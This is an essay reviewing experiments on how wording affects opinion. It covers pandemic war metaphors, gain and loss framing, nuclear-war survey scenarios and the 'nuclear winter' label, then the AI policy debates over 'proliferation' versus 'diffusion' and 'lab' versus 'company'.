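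The researchers attribute the results to people seeing war as the government's responsibility and a struggle as their own. They asked 437 other people to match the two words to aspects of the pandemic, and the answers mostly fit this explanation. It might explain why "war" would do little for mask-wearing. It explains the curfew result less well, because a curfew is a government measure, and a word that makes people look to the government should, if anything, have raised support for it. The experiments also had no neutral version, so "struggle" may have raised support or "war" may have lowered it.

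Blankshain, Glick and Lupton (2022) also found that war language had minimal effects on Americans' views of pandemic policies and of what individuals should do. But according to the summary published by LSE (2022), it made readers more likely to think that essential workers were motivated by pay rather than service, an effect its users would not have wanted.

War metaphors have had clearer effects in studies of other topics. Schnepf and Christmann cite a 2017 experiment in which people who read about a "war" on climate change reported more urgency than people who read about a "race" against it. Writers on AI also use the race metaphor. Schnepf and Christmann also cite work in which people who read about cancer as an "enemy" were less willing to give up habits such as smoking, perhaps because fighting an enemy suggests attack, whereas prevention often means doing without something.

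### What you gain and what you lose

In the largest of the pandemic experiments, Dorison, Coles and colleagues (2022) tested whether health messages should stress gains or losses. Between April and September 2020 they recruited 15,929 people in 84 countries, who answered in 48 languages. All of them read the same four recommendations, based on WHO advice, to stay home, avoid unnecessary shopping, cover their faces in public, and isolate after exposure. Half read that they could protect themselves and others by following the steps, and half that they could endanger themselves and others by not following them. The team wrote three versions of each message to check that no single phrase was responsible for any effect.

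This test compared how persuasive the two messages were when they described the consequences of either following or ignoring the same advice. In the 1981 disease problem, people instead chose between a certain outcome and a gamble.

The loss message made people more anxious than the gain message did, with anxiety averaging 2.58 versus 2.30 on a five-point scale (d = 0.25). This increase was about one and a half times the difference in anxiety between people who had been exposed to the virus and people who had not. The effect varied little between countries and appeared in all 162 alternative analyses.

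The other outcomes barely changed. Intentions to follow the advice rose by 0.03 on a seven-point scale, and support for stronger government powers rose by 0.04. The share of people who wanted more information about COVID-19 fell by 1.2 percentage points. With nearly 8,000 people per message, the researchers could reliably detect an effect of about d = 0.05, so this null result is much more informative than the null results from the naming and metaphor experiments.

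Intentions already averaged 6.47 out of 7, leaving almost no room for a message to raise them. This can't fully explain the lack of effect, because support for government powers averaged 5.67 and had room to rise. The researchers also note that they tested a single exposure, and that a sustained campaign might do more.

### Feelings moved and policies mostly did not

In these experiments, wording most reliably affected how people felt just after reading. It had some effect on whom they blamed and, in the United States, on how fast they thought the virus was spreading. It had little effect on their policy views or intentions to act. The one clear shift in policy support was on American curfews, where the less dramatic word produced more support. The gloomy message in the 63-country climate experiment also did little to raise policy support.

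This is roughly what we would expect if anxiety is only one of many influences on political views. Suppose that a rise of one standard deviation in anxiety increased support for restrictions by a fifth of a standard deviation (an invented figure). A message that raised anxiety by 0.25 standard deviations would then raise support by only 0.05, about the smallest effect that even the 84-country trial could reliably detect. The measured effect on support for government powers in that trial was 0.03. So fear may well influence policy views, but different wording produces too little extra fear to change them much. Campaigners who test warnings by asking how worried people feel will therefore tend to overestimate how much the wording increases support for a law.

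### A present emergency and a forecast danger

During the pandemic, people saw daily death counts, closed schools and sick relatives, and many had already heard their leaders talk of war, so an article that said "battle" instead of "struggle" added very little. Almost everyone also already agreed with the basic advice, at least in what they told researchers.

Unlike the pandemic, a forecast danger, such as a future AI system that escapes human control, is something most people know only through descriptions. Wording could therefore matter more, as it did for people who knew little about basketball. Dorison and his colleagues similarly suggest testing gain and loss messages on new issues where people have not yet formed opinions. The pandemic null results are thus weaker evidence about AI than one would expect from their sample sizes.

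There are also reasons to expect the opposite. A distant danger is easier to ignore, whatever it is called, and people can't check the forecast against events as they could check a warning about next month's infections. During the pandemic, an anxious reader could also do something useful that same day, such as wear a mask. A 2015 meta-analysis by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues found that frightening messages work better when they also tell people they can do something effective about the threat. Most warnings about AI catastrophe give ordinary readers no comparable action to take, so more frightening wording could produce the anxiety seen in the 84-country trial with even less chance of changing behavior.

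## Describing nuclear war: what changed minds and what did not

Almost nobody alive has seen a nuclear attack on a city, so people judge nuclear war from descriptions. Since about 2010, political scientists have varied those descriptions in survey experiments. Most of these experiments changed the facts of an invented scenario, such as how many people a strike would kill, and not the wording. The results show how much facts shift opinion, which gives a standard for judging claims about the effects of word choice.

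### Success rates and death tolls

Many scholars believe in a "nuclear taboo", a moral rule against using nuclear weapons so strong that people won't consider breaking it. *Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) tested whether Americans hold such a rule. Respondents read a mock news story about an al-Qaeda laboratory in Syria that was working on a nuclear bomb. The United States could attack it with a nuclear or a conventional strike, and both were expected to kill the same number of civilians. When each strike had a 90 per cent chance of success, about a fifth of respondents preferred the nuclear one. When the conventional strike had only a 45 per cent chance, about half preferred the nuclear one. Those who opposed the nuclear strike mainly feared setting a precedent that might lead other countries to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies.

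Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino wrote a scenario modelled on the choice President Truman faced in 1945. Iran has attacked an American ship, and the United States can either continue an invasion that will kill 20,000 more of its soldiers or end the war by bombing the Iranian city of Mashhad. *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?* reports that 56 per cent of respondents preferred a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians, and 67 per cent preferred a conventional strike that would kill the same number.

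Another group read that the nuclear strike would kill 2 million civilians. *Americans largely support using nukes, even against civilians* (The Journalist's Resource, 2017) reports that 52.3 per cent of this group preferred the ground war, so almost 48 per cent still chose the strike. Support was only 8 points lower than in the version with one-twentieth as many deaths. The survey had 780 respondents, or at most 260 per version, so even this drop could be due to chance. Psychologists call this insensitivity psychic numbing, because people's feeling for victims grows far more slowly than the number of victims.

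The 11-point gap between the nuclear and conventional strikes comes closest to isolating the effect of the word "nuclear", but a nuclear bomb also brings radiation and the risk of setting a precedent, so respondents may have been reacting to real differences. The same doubt applies to a newer experiment by David Allison, Stephen Herzog and Lauren Sukin, in which respondents judged strikes with randomly combined features. Peace Research Center Prague's *What makes a weapon too horrific to use?* reports that the type of weapon mattered even when deaths and effectiveness were the same. Testing the effect of the word alone would require describing the same weapon under two names.

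*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) describes a larger version of the Iran study, conducted in 2024 with 2,957 Americans. The researchers varied how many American soldiers the ground war would kill. Support for the strike that would kill 100,000 civilians was 13.8 per cent when the story gave no figure for American deaths and 50 per cent when it gave 40,000. For the strike that would kill 2 million, support rose from 14.8 to 35.9 per cent. Women supported the strikes more than men did at every stated number of American deaths, but less than men when the story gave no number.

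One comparison in this study resembles the disease problem. A strike that cut American deaths from 8,000 to zero won more support than one that cut them from 20,000 to 12,000, though each would save 8,000 soldiers. Prospect theory predicts this, but the two situations also differ in whether any American soldiers still die, and a respondent might reasonably care about that.

### Adding an option

Later in the same survey, respondents learned of a revised plan. They could now choose between the ground war, a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians, and one that would kill 2 million. The table gives the percentage who wanted either nuclear strike.

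| Civilian deaths in the first nuclear option | Support with one strike on offer | Support with both on offer |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 31.6 | 32.2 |
| 2 million | 27.6 | 40.0 |

Part of the 12-point rise in the second row is consistent behaviour, since someone who rejects killing 2 million people but would accept killing 100,000 ought to switch. The first row shows that when the smaller strike is the only one on offer, the share of people who accept it is about 4 points higher than the share who accept the larger one. That leaves about 8 points that the lower death toll doesn't explain. By the end both groups faced the same three options, and the main difference between them was which strike they had seen first. One respondent who switched called the smaller strike "kind of like a bargain". The researchers warn that advisers could steer a president through the list of options they prepare,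 whether they mean to or not.

Offering a peace deal can also reduce support for a nuclear strike. Sagan and Valentino gave some respondents the option of a deal that would leave Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Khamenei, as a spiritual figure without political power. *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War* (Preble, 2017) reports that 41.1 per cent chose the deal and 40.3 per cent chose the strike, compared with 56 per cent who chose the strike when no deal was offered.

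Charli Carpenter and Alex Montgomery went further and removed the list of options. According to UMass Amherst, where Carpenter teaches, most people who could answer in their own words rejected both the bombing and the ground war, and asked for negotiation, withdrawal or attacks on military targets. Respondents who first had to think about law and ethics were also much less likely to agree to bomb the city. Conversely, people who had just read the Iran scenario were more likely to say that bombing civilians was legal. Carpenter considers the open question more accurate. It better shows what people want, while the forced choice shows what they would tolerate if a government said nothing else was possible.

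### Arguments against the ban treaty

In 2017, 122 countries adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans both owning and using them. No nuclear-armed state has joined, and the United States government has tried to discredit the treaty. *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty* (Herzog, Baron and Gibbons, 2022) tested whether such criticism changed the views of 1,219 Americans. Some read official objections, either that the treaty would harm security or that it had institutional flaws. Others read about social groups' views of it.

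The official objections raised opposition to the treaty most, but no message did much to change respondents' existing opposition to nuclear arms. Each of the survey's four or more versions had at most about 300 readers, so this null result rules out only shifts of about 11 points or more on an evenly split question. Daarstad, Park and Balogh reproduced the main finding from the original data and also reported that women responded more to the security objection and men to the institutional one.

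This is the opposite of the pandemic experiments, where wording changed feelings but barely changed policy views. This is probably because the objections gave people arguments about a treaty few Americans knew, whereas most already had an opinion of nuclear weapons. When the same team ran a similar survey in Japan, where about three-quarters of people wanted their country to join the treaty, neither arguments nor social pressure lowered support much. Japanese people have heard about nuclear weapons from survivors for decades, which may have made their views harder to change.

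### Cohn on "clean bombs"

The best-known argument about nuclear wording is about the language experts use. In 1984 Carol Cohn, an American scholar of gender and security, joined a summer workshop taught by nuclear strategists and then spent a year among them. Her 1987 article *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals* lists their vocabulary. "Collateral damage" meant dead civilians. "Clean bombs" were weapons that released more of their energy as blast and less as radiation. The term describes the fallout accurately but leaves out the people the blast would kill.

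Cohn's argument goes beyond euphemism. She found the jargon quick and enjoyable to use, and the more she spoke it, the less nuclear war frightened her. It described what happens to weapons, so a speaker could discuss an attack at length without mentioning a victim. It had no word for peace, and the nearest term was "strategic stability". The strategists listened to her when she used the jargon and treated her as ignorant when she went back to plain English, but the jargon made her own questions hard to ask.

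Nobody appears to have tested this claim directly, by teaching the vocabulary to randomly chosen people and comparing their judgments with those of people who learned the same facts in plain words. Psychologists have tested the simpler idea that soft words make acts seem more acceptable. In experiments with 1,906 Americans, published in 2021, Alexander Walker and colleagues found that participants judged an action more favourably when it had an agreeable name, such as "enhanced interrogation" for torture. Describing the action in detail reduced the difference but did not remove it.

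Describing mass death in plain language doesn't guarantee that people will be horrified by it. Respondents to the Iran scenarios read exactly how many civilians would die, and in 2015 almost half still chose to kill 2 million. If strategists feel little about mass death, their vocabulary is at most one cause.

### Describing the injuries

*Do Americans Support Using Nuclear Weapons Because They Don't Understand the Consequences?* (Koch and Wells, 2019) tested whether explicitly describing the effects of a nuclear strike changes support for it. Respondents chose between a nuclear and a conventional strike on a foreign nuclear weapons facility. Some read only the basic scenario, others also read what each strike would do to buildings and the environment, and a third group read what each would do to civilians. Preference for the nuclear strike was 22 per cent with no description and 14 per cent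 after the description of human suffering. Approval of a president who ordered the nuclear strike fell much further, from 67 to 35 per cent.

That 32-point fall is one of the largest effects of any message in this field, because the description corrected a mistaken belief that bore directly on the choice. Koch and Wells note that many people believe nuclear weapons kill quickly or even painlessly, and one respondent chose the nuclear strike to spare people a lingering death. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, encouraged the same belief in 1945 when he told a Senate committee that radiation was a pleasant way to die.

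### What people do when they hear about nuclear winter

Soot from burning cities could rise high into the atmosphere, block sunlight for years, and ruin harvests far from the fighting. Ingram (2023), in *Public awareness of nuclear winter and implications for escalation control*, surveyed 1,500 people in the United States and 1,500 in Britain and found that few knew much about this subject either. More said they had learned about it from the debates of the 1980s than from recent news or research.

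Half the respondents in the United States and Britain spent a minute looking at two infographics with estimates of how many people would starve after nuclear wars of different sizes. Ingram told them that scientists disagreed about the scale. Everyone then read fictional news reports in which Russia exploded three nuclear weapons over Ukraine, and said how far they would support various responses. Among Americans, support for a nuclear strike on Russia was about 21 per cent in the group that had not seen the infographics, compared with 17.5 per cent in the group that had. In Britain the figures were 21 and 18 per cent.

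Ingram reports these gaps as falls of 16 and 13 per cent, which sound larger than 3 or 4 percentage points. He also describes all the quoted statistics as significant, but by the usual two-sided test the gaps are significant only when the two countries are combined. The American fall came entirely from Democrats, of whom 96 supported retaliation without the infographics and 66 with them. Among all other Americans the number rose from 62 to 65. The informed group had also answered questions about how many people would die in a nuclear war, so the infographics may not account for the whole difference.

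This is a small effect for information about billions of deaths, but respondents were considering a response to a limited attack, and some may have doubted that three bombs would lead to a war large enough to change the climate.

### Was "nuclear winter" a fair name?

The atmospheric scientist Richard Turco coined the term "nuclear winter" for a 1983 study he wrote with four colleagues, including the astronomer Carl Sagan. They calculated that after a war of several thousand megatons, land temperatures could fall to between −15 and −25°C. Carl Sagan presented the idea in *Parade*, a Sunday magazine, almost two months before the study appeared in *Science*. Critics accused the group of using a frightening phrase to promote a political message.

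The model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air above dry land, with no oceans to supply warmth and no seasons. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider reported much milder cooling from a three-dimensional model that included oceans and seasons, and suggested that "nuclear fall" would be a better description. Turco's group replied in 1990 with revised estimates, in which summer temperatures in the middle of continents could still drop below freezing.

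Later modelling supported the name "nuclear winter" for the largest wars. In 2007 Alan Robock and colleagues simulated a war using most of the American and Russian arsenals. They found that the planet would cool by 7 to 8°C on average, more than in the last ice age, and stay cold for years. For a war between India and Pakistan with 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs, the same group found average cooling of a little over 1°C, which could still cause famine but which few people would call winter.

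The main dispute now is over how much soot would rise high enough to cause a global winter. Researchers at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, concluded in 2018 that a war between India and Pakistan would probably not send up enough. Ingram counters that smoke from Canadian wildfires in 2017 rose as high as 23 kilometres and stayed in the stratosphere for more than eight months. A 2022 study estimated that a full war between the United States and Russia could starve five billion people in three years. "Winter" is therefore a fair summary of a full war between the United States and Russia, but an exaggeration for one between India and Pakistan. Ingram tested the effect of information about nuclear winter rather than the name, and no published experiment seems to have compared public reactions to "nuclear winter" and "nuclear fall", so the effect of the name itself is unknown.

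### *The Day After*

On 20 November 1983, about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas City and its survivors in nearby Lawrence, Kansas. Campaigners often cite it as proof that vivid communication works. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, a paper on AI warnings, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) say the film affected both public opinion and policy.

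Surveys taken at the time give little support to the claim that the film changed public opinion. William Adams and colleagues at George Washington University polled Americans by telephone just before and just after the broadcast and found almost no change in views on arms control or defence spending. Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman, who also compared opinions before and after, found some shifts but traced part of them to the surrounding news coverage. The film followed weeks of publicity, so some people may have changed their minds before the first interview. Support for a freeze on nuclear arsenals was already above 70 per cent in many polls, so it had limited room to rise.

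The film may have mattered more through its effect on President Reagan, who saw it in October and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". He later signed a major arms treaty with the Soviet Union, but he had disliked nuclear weapons for years and had a new Soviet leader to negotiate with, so nobody can say how much the film contributed.

The two-hour film changed opinion less than a few paragraphs from Koch and Wells did. The studies measured different things, and a survey read in one sitting has the advantages described earlier, but content probably explains much of the gap. Viewers in 1983 already knew that nuclear war would be terrible. They disagreed about whether a freeze or a stronger arsenal was more likely to prevent one, and the film did not address that question. George Shultz, Reagan's secretary of state, went on television straight afterwards and said that avoiding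 such a war was already the government's policy. The paragraphs about burns and radiation, by contrast, gave readers a reason to prefer one of the two strikes they were comparing.

Neither Koch and Wells nor Ingram gave a comparison group the same facts in dry language, so neither can show how much the vivid presentation added. Their results do suggest that anyone writing a warning, about AI or anything else, should check whether a reader who believed every word would have a new reason to choose one policy over another.

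## "Proliferation" or "diffusion": naming the spread of AI capabilities

Writers on AI have taken one of their main policy words, "proliferation", from the nuclear field. They use it for the spread of AI capabilities to people or governments that lacked them. Others call this "diffusion", a term from research on how inventions catch on. An entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, links "proliferation" mainly to weapons of mass destruction and notes that people sometimes use "diffusion" for other technologies, such as advanced AI. The two words make different policies seem natural.

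### From dividing cells to nuclear weapons

Biologists use "proliferation" for growth by cell division. Life depends on it, but the term comes up most often in research on cancer, in which cells escape the controls on their growth. In *Reimagining Security* (1994), the political scientist David Mutimer argued that nuclear policy adopted this imagery along with the word. In this picture, the American bomb project is the original cell, the technology multiplies outward from it, and disaster follows unless someone imposes control from outside.

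If a problem has a source, the obvious remedy is to cut off the supply. Countries that export nuclear equipment formed the Zangger Committee and the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on what to restrict. A Canadian plan to stop the production of new weapons became known as the "suffocation proposal". Mutimer finds the name fitting because suffocating an organism would stop it from reproducing.

The imagery also makes the spread look automatic. Mutimer's example is the book title *How Nuclear Weapons Spread*, which makes the weapons the subject of the verb. Governments and firms, many of them Western, supplied the technology, and other governments wanted it for their own reasons. A policy aimed only at equipment does not address those reasons. Iraq worked on a bomb although it had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it used methods so outdated that exporters no longer controlled them tightly.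 After the 1991 Gulf War, Western leaders extended the word "proliferation" to chemical and biological weapons, missiles and even conventional arms, and Mutimer thinks they extended the flawed remedy too.

Mutimer's evidence is that the policies match the image, but the policies could have shaped the image instead. Nobody can build a nuclear bomb without enriched uranium or plutonium, so officials had a good reason to control supplies whatever they called the problem. They also did things that the image leaves out. The United States discouraged West Germany and Japan from building bombs by promising to defend them, and the 1970 treaty offered countries without nuclear weapons help with nuclear power. Mutimer called the technology-centred approach "almost doomed to fail". Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, though scholars had predicted thirty or forty by 1980. Supply controls may not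 be the reason, but the approach as a whole has done better than he expected.

His point about whom the word leaves out has held up better. The treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and forbids everyone else to acquire them. Indian diplomats rejected this arrangement and spoke of "disarmament", which includes existing arsenals in the problem. The American theorist Kenneth Waltz objected to "proliferation" for a different reason. In a 1981 essay arguing that more nuclear states might make war less likely, he used "spread" because only the superpowers' stockpiles had multiplied quickly.

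### From hybrid corn to national power

In physics, diffusion is the movement of particles from where they are concentrated to where they are sparse, as when a drop of ink spreads through a glass of water. Social scientists borrowed the word for the spread of customs and inventions. In 1943 Bryce Ryan and Neal Gross described how hybrid corn seed spread in two Iowa farming communities, where all but two of 259 farmers adopted it between 1928 and 1941. Many first heard of the seed from salesmen, but their neighbours' experience did more to convince them. The sociologist Everett Rogers built on such studies in *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962), a general theory in which adoption starts slowly, speeds up as people copy one another, and levels off when few are left to persuade.

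Rogers later criticised his own field for "pro-innovation bias", the assumption that everyone ought to adopt whatever is spreading. One of his examples was his own misjudgment of an Iowa farmer he interviewed in 1954. The farmer refused to use chemical sprays because they killed earthworms and songbirds, and Rogers classified him as a laggard. Once organic farming had become respectable, Rogers thought the farmer looked like a pioneer.

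Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, applied "diffusion" to competition between states in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that when a technology has uses throughout the economy, as electricity did, the advantage goes to the country that adopts it most widely. Many analysts assume instead that countries rise by dominating the newest industries. In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States pulled ahead economically, in part because it trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers who put machine tools to use across industries. A government that accepts this argument will worry less about which country has the best AI model and more about whether its hospitals and small firms have staff who can use one.

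| | "Proliferation" | "Diffusion" |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the capability at first | A few holders, whose possession is taken for granted | Inventors and early adopters, who are ahead for a time |
| Who gets it next | Hostile states, terrorists | Ordinary firms, workers and households |
| Is the spread bad? | Yes, unless someone shows otherwise | No, unless someone shows otherwise |
| What drives it | The technology itself, when controls fail | Adopters' choices, which depend on cost and skills |
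| Remedy that follows | Restrict supply, inspect, punish smuggling | Train people, cut costs, remove obstacles |

Writers can go against these tendencies. Michael Horowitz's 2010 book *The Diffusion of Military Power* covers nuclear weapons and suicide terrorism. But they usually have to add a qualifier. When the political scientist John Mearsheimer wanted some European countries to acquire nuclear weapons after the Cold War, he recommended "limited and carefully managed proliferation".

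The words can also refer to different events. People who speak of proliferation usually count how many actors hold a technology, while people who speak of diffusion look at how widely and how well it is used. When millions of people use a chatbot that runs on its developer's computers, the technology diffuses with almost no proliferation, because the users don't possess the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. If a criminal group steals the weights, the model has proliferated, even though almost no more people are using it.

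### Nonproliferation as an answer to AI misuse

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) published *Superintelligence Strategy*. One part of it proposes nonproliferation, citing controls on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons as precedent, to keep AI that could help someone commit mass murder away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Governments would track advanced chips to stop smugglers from diverting them, AI developers would guard their models' weights against theft, and technical safeguards would make models less likely to help an attacker. All three measures fit Mutimer's picture of a dangerous thing that must not leave its source.

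In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University and a former member of OpenAI's board, agrees that advanced AI could soon help attackers cause catastrophic harm and that some will try. She rejects nonproliferation as the remedy because of how training costs change. Training the best model in the world costs more each year, but matching any fixed level of performance quickly gets cheaper. A government can therefore monitor the frontier, where only a few developers can afford to work, but it can't indefinitely stop people from reaching a capability that was at the frontier several years ago. The ability to help a novice make a virus is a fixed capability of this kind.

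A simple calculation shows how much time restrictions might buy. Suppose that training a dangerous model first costs $100 million, that the cost of matching it falls fourfold every year, and that a terrorist group can spend $100,000 (all three figures are invented). The wait until the group can afford the model is

years = log(first cost ÷ budget) ÷ log(yearly fall in cost)

which is log(1,000)/log(4), or about five years. Chip controls that doubled the group's costs would add only six months. If costs fell tenfold every year, the whole wait would shrink to three years, and a group that stole the weights or downloaded them legally would not have to wait at all.

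Toner makes the same point with an imaginary history of nuclear weapons. If the amount of uranium needed for a weapon had kept shrinking, inspectors would eventually have had to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. Controls would have become more invasive and less effective every year.

She proposes to treat the delay as an "adaptation buffer", a period in which governments know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. They could improve the security of power grids, screen orders for synthetic DNA and build up capacity to make vaccines quickly. She would still use limited restrictions to lengthen the buffer, and she concedes that very fast progress could make it too short. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* draws a similar conclusion, arguing that cheap models that run on local hardware make misuse nearly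 impossible to detect, so methods based on nuclear safeguards no longer suffice.

*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2025), published in the online magazine AI Frontiers, attacks the comparison with nuclear weapons more directly. It gives three reasons why the comparison fails. Most uses of AI have nothing to do with weapons, whereas the bomb is the most important political fact about nuclear technology. Even an old, crude bomb changes a country's position in the world, while the value of an AI model rises gradually with its performance. And AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium, an input that a few countries can withhold. Horowitz and Kahn describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that others can't get without them.

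The last reason matters most for policy, and it is open to dispute. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) compares advanced chips to uranium, because few actors can get enough of them and the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's supply. It argues that the important difference between AI and nuclear technology is the lack of a clear line between civil and military AI. Horowitz and Kahn counter that chips are smuggled into China on a large scale, that Chinese firms have an incentive to build their own, and that software improvements reduce the need for the best chips. Both positions have some merit. Chips are scarce enough to slow a rival trying to train the largest models, but scarcity does little to stop someone from running a model that already exists.

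Restrictions are also hard to maintain. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out that nuclear nonproliferation took decades of diplomacy, continuing investment and even military confrontation, and that the need for uranium at least made it partly enforceable.

### A "diffusion" rule that restricted diffusion

In its last days in office, the Biden administration used the gentler word, "diffusion", for a set of restrictions. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued by the US Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, was intended "to regulate the global diffusion" of the most advanced AI models and large clusters of chips. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*, the rule exempted 18 allies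 from its limits, capped chip exports to about 120 countries, and barred them to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. It also placed the first export controls on the weights of certain advanced models.

The officials' reasons would have suited a nonproliferation treaty. They feared that AI would help people without expertise build weapons of mass destruction, support cyberattacks and enable mass surveillance. But they also expected large benefits from AI in trusted hands, and the Bureau of Industry and Security promised "responsible diffusion". Like Mearsheimer's "carefully managed", the word "responsible" suggests that the spread will be controlled, though Mearsheimer was recommending the spread of something dangerous and the bureau was restricting the spread of something useful.

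Few people affected by the rule seem to have been reassured by its name. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. According to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, the Commerce Department called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic". Those complaints are about the policy. Companies that sell chips read the provisions, and the gentler name did not change the cap on their sales.

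Rescinding the rule took another year and a half. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found in 2026 that the May 2025 announcement had only begun the process, so the rule had not yet been rescinded. The department planned a replacement that would enable the "secure deployment" of American AI abroad. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reported that the department withdrew a draft from White House review in March 2026. In November 2026, the department rescinded most of the original rule, including the controls on model weights.

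The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), refers to promoting "global adoption" of American technology for "legitimate commercial purposes", but the rule it announces adds new restrictions. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide large amounts of computing to companies based in China. With some exceptions for American companies, they also need a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand.

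In under two years, officials moved from "diffusion" to "deployment" to "adoption". All three words present the spread of American AI as welcome, and under both administrations they accompanied limits on who could have it. The two administrations' policies differ a great deal, in ways a reader could not have worked out from these words. The government has dropped a worldwide system of caps and now relies more on controls aimed at particular countries and at customers headquartered in China.

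### Which disputes are about the word

One way to separate a dispute about wording from a dispute about policy is to replace both words with "spread" and see what the two sides still disagree about.

Toner would still disagree with *Superintelligence Strategy*, which she reads as a plan to deny dangerous capabilities to rogue actors indefinitely. She thinks no government can do this without unacceptable sacrifices. She finds that her disagreement with other advocates of nonproliferation often shrinks when she asks what they mean. Many want to delay the open release of new capabilities by a year or two, keep China from stealing American models and give defenders time to prepare, which is close to her own view. She suspects that some of them also worry about AI systems taking over, but talk about terrorists because that sounds more respectable. Listeners then hear a call for permanent surveillance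 that the speakers did not intend.

Horowitz and Kahn's objection would also stand if the word changed, because it concerns whether anyone can control the inputs to AI. They use both words in a single article, where they doubt that governments can control "model proliferation" and distinguish buying time from trying to "lock down technology diffusion". The case for restrictions doesn't depend on nuclear vocabulary either. Anderljung and Hazell argue in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse* that "restricting access to some AI capabilities" will probably become more necessary as AI advances. This phrase describes a measure without specifying which capabilities or whose access it would restrict.

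A comment on the EA Forum entry defends "proliferation", arguing that the nuclear debates hold lessons for AI. It adds that "technology diffusion" usually means gradual uptake by a whole population, while the worry about AI is that the tiny circle of people with the most advanced technology will grow into a small or moderate one, and that one of them will misuse it. This defence is strong for a model that could help someone start a pandemic, because a single malicious user could be enough and the number of other people who find the model useful matters little.

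The same comment concedes that "proliferation" undersells the benefits of AI and could seem to skew the argument against openness. The defence of the word works for a specific dangerous capability but weakens as the word is applied more broadly. A general-purpose model that writes software and explains medical test results is mostly used for things nobody wants to stop. Calling its release "proliferation" classes it with weapons before weighing those benefits, though "diffusion" leaves out the people who want to use it for an attack.

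India's objection to the nuclear treaty also has a counterpart in AI, because "proliferation" directs attention to the next holder and implies that the present ones are safe. People who mainly fear that an AI system will escape human control should find this misleading, since the danger would begin at the developer that built the system, before anything had spread. Relatedly, Toner leaves takeover risk out of her argument for adaptation because people have long experience of adapting to criminals with better tools but none of living with machines more capable than themselves.

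### What other experiments suggest about the choice

Mutimer worked from speeches, treaties and official statements. His claim that a metaphor narrows the remedies people consider resembles the disputed finding about describing crime as a beast or a virus. That dispute should lower confidence in his claim somewhat, but it can't refute it, because officials used "proliferation" for decades and built institutions around it, and a questionnaire that takes a few minutes can't reproduce that well.

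For the general public, the "carbon tax" experiment may be a better guide. If people associate "proliferation" with nuclear weapons, they may already dislike the word, as they did "tax", and might then support a policy called "AI nonproliferation" more than the same limits under another name. But many respondents may not clearly understand either word. Some may think "diffusion" refers to image software, because it is also the name of a common technique for generating images with AI. Low concern about "AI diffusion" in a poll could reflect confusion, just as low concern about "climate justice" partly reflected unfamiliarity.

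Either label would probably matter less than a description of who might get which capabilities, since Koch and Wells's account of civilian suffering moved opinion far more than any climate label did. A reader who learns that a terrorist group could download a model able to help it make a virus has reason for concern whether the spread is called "proliferation" or "diffusion".

People who follow AI policy may also infer a speaker's position from the choice of word, through the information leakage that Sher and McKenzie described. In this debate, "proliferation" suggests that the speaker favours restrictions. Such inferences can be wrong. An exporter who had seen only the title of the January 2025 framework, which used "diffusion", could reasonably have expected it to make selling chips abroad easier, but it tightened export controls.

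## "Lab" or "company": naming the firms that build AI

People disagree about what to call the firms that build AI, as they do about whether to call the spread of AI capabilities "proliferation" or "diffusion". Journalists and policy researchers often use "AI labs" for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train some of the most capable AI models and sell access to them. Critics think the word "lab" makes these large businesses sound like university departments.

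### The case against "lab"

*Stop calling them labs* (sawyer, 2025), an EA Forum post, argues that the word makes these firms sound like "harmless groups" extending human knowledge, when they are profit-seeking corporations. Laboratories don't sell software to hundreds of millions of people, hire large numbers of lobbyists or compete for tens of billions of dollars of investment. The post accepts that the firms contain labs, meaning research teams, but objects to calling the entire firm a lab. Its examples of real AI labs are university groups and small research organisations such as Redwood Research.

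The novelist Robin Sloan made much the same case eighteen months later in *You don't have to tell them “labs”* (Sloan, 2026). He argues that the word elevates the firms' work while projecting "a kind of innocence". It recalls Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, whose scientists won several Nobel Prizes. Sloan thinks all three firms began as real labs but stopped being so when they turned to selling products, and he notes that a firm hiring "Growth Account Executives" is a company. He makes a possible exception for SSI, a secretive start-up that may still only do research.

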